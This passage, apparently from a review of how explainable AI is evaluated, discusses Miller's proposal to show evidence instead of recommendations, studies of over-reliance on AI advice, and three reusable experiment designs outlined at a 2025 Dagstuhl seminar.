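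Lai and Tan would keep a person in charge of some decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. They argue, for example, that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically. The person's role in such cases is to take responsibility, and they need reasons they can defend to others. Evaluators could test whether those reasons are true and whether the person understands them, but the person's accuracy on the test cases would not show either.

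### Evidence instead of a recommendation

DARPA's main comparison was between a recommendation with an explanation and the same recommendation without one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that for some decisions the recommendation itself is the problem, because people tend to fix on an answer once they have seen it, and the explanation covers only why that answer is right. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and lets the user choose which options to examine.

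Miller illustrates this with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights the three plausible diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees the evidence for it, which is the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, which is the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour. The doctor can then look at the evidence on melanoma in the same way.

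Some research on how people decide supports the idea. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues also describe a nutrition experiment in which people who saw only an AI's explanations made better decisions and learned more than people who saw its recommendations, with or without explanations.

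Miller's paper is a proposal and does not test the prototype. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options will probably take more effort. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the AI's explanations slightly more (0.26). The people who most need to check the AI may therefore benefit least from being shown evidence.

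Withholding the answer is also a disadvantage when the AI is much better than its users. In Lai and Tan's experiment, explanations without the AI's answers improved accuracy only slightly. The experiment was not a fair test of Miller's idea, because the highlights did not show which answer each word supported. Even so, someone who can barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones may not be able to weigh the evidence either. Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. Miller accepts that showing the AI's recommendation may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

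Performance is still a good way to compare the two designs. An experimenter could give some doctors a recommendation with an explanation and others the evidence alone, then score their diagnoses. Measures of over-reliance would not work for the second group, since it has no recommendation to follow.

### Designs that other researchers can reuse

Results are hard to compare when every team designs its own test. At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding, in 160 publications, nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI. The participants responded by outlining three experiments that others could adapt, each for a different use of explanations.

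In one, for debugging, medical experts correct a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. Some of the experts see explanations and some don't. The developers retrain the model on the corrections and test it on new images. The outline suggests 20 images with 3 mistakes among them, because more mistakes might destroy the experts' trust. But if everyone sees the same 20 images, the result depends on 3 mistakes, however many experts take part. Several sets of images with different mistakes would be safer.

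Another is for auditing a system that screens job applicants. Applicants, hiring managers, job-centre staff and watchdogs look at different explanations and judge whether the system is fair. Most of the proposed measures cover what these people think and understand. Including some systems with a known bias would also show whether people's judgements are correct.

The third outline is closest to the ergonomic experiment. One intensive-care bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which patient gets it. The nurse first decides alone, then sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency and decides again. Some nurses see only the ranking, and the others also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right 80 percent of the time, and the experimenter reports results separately for its right and wrong rankings. Nurses earn partial credit for picking a patient near the top of the correct ranking.

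The outline doesn't specify the number of decisions or include a placebo explanation, but both omissions are easy to fix. It also assumes that one patient is the correct choice, and experienced nurses might well disagree about that. If they do, the experimenter could first have a group of nurses rank the patients, then score participants against the spread of those rankings, as Turek proposes.
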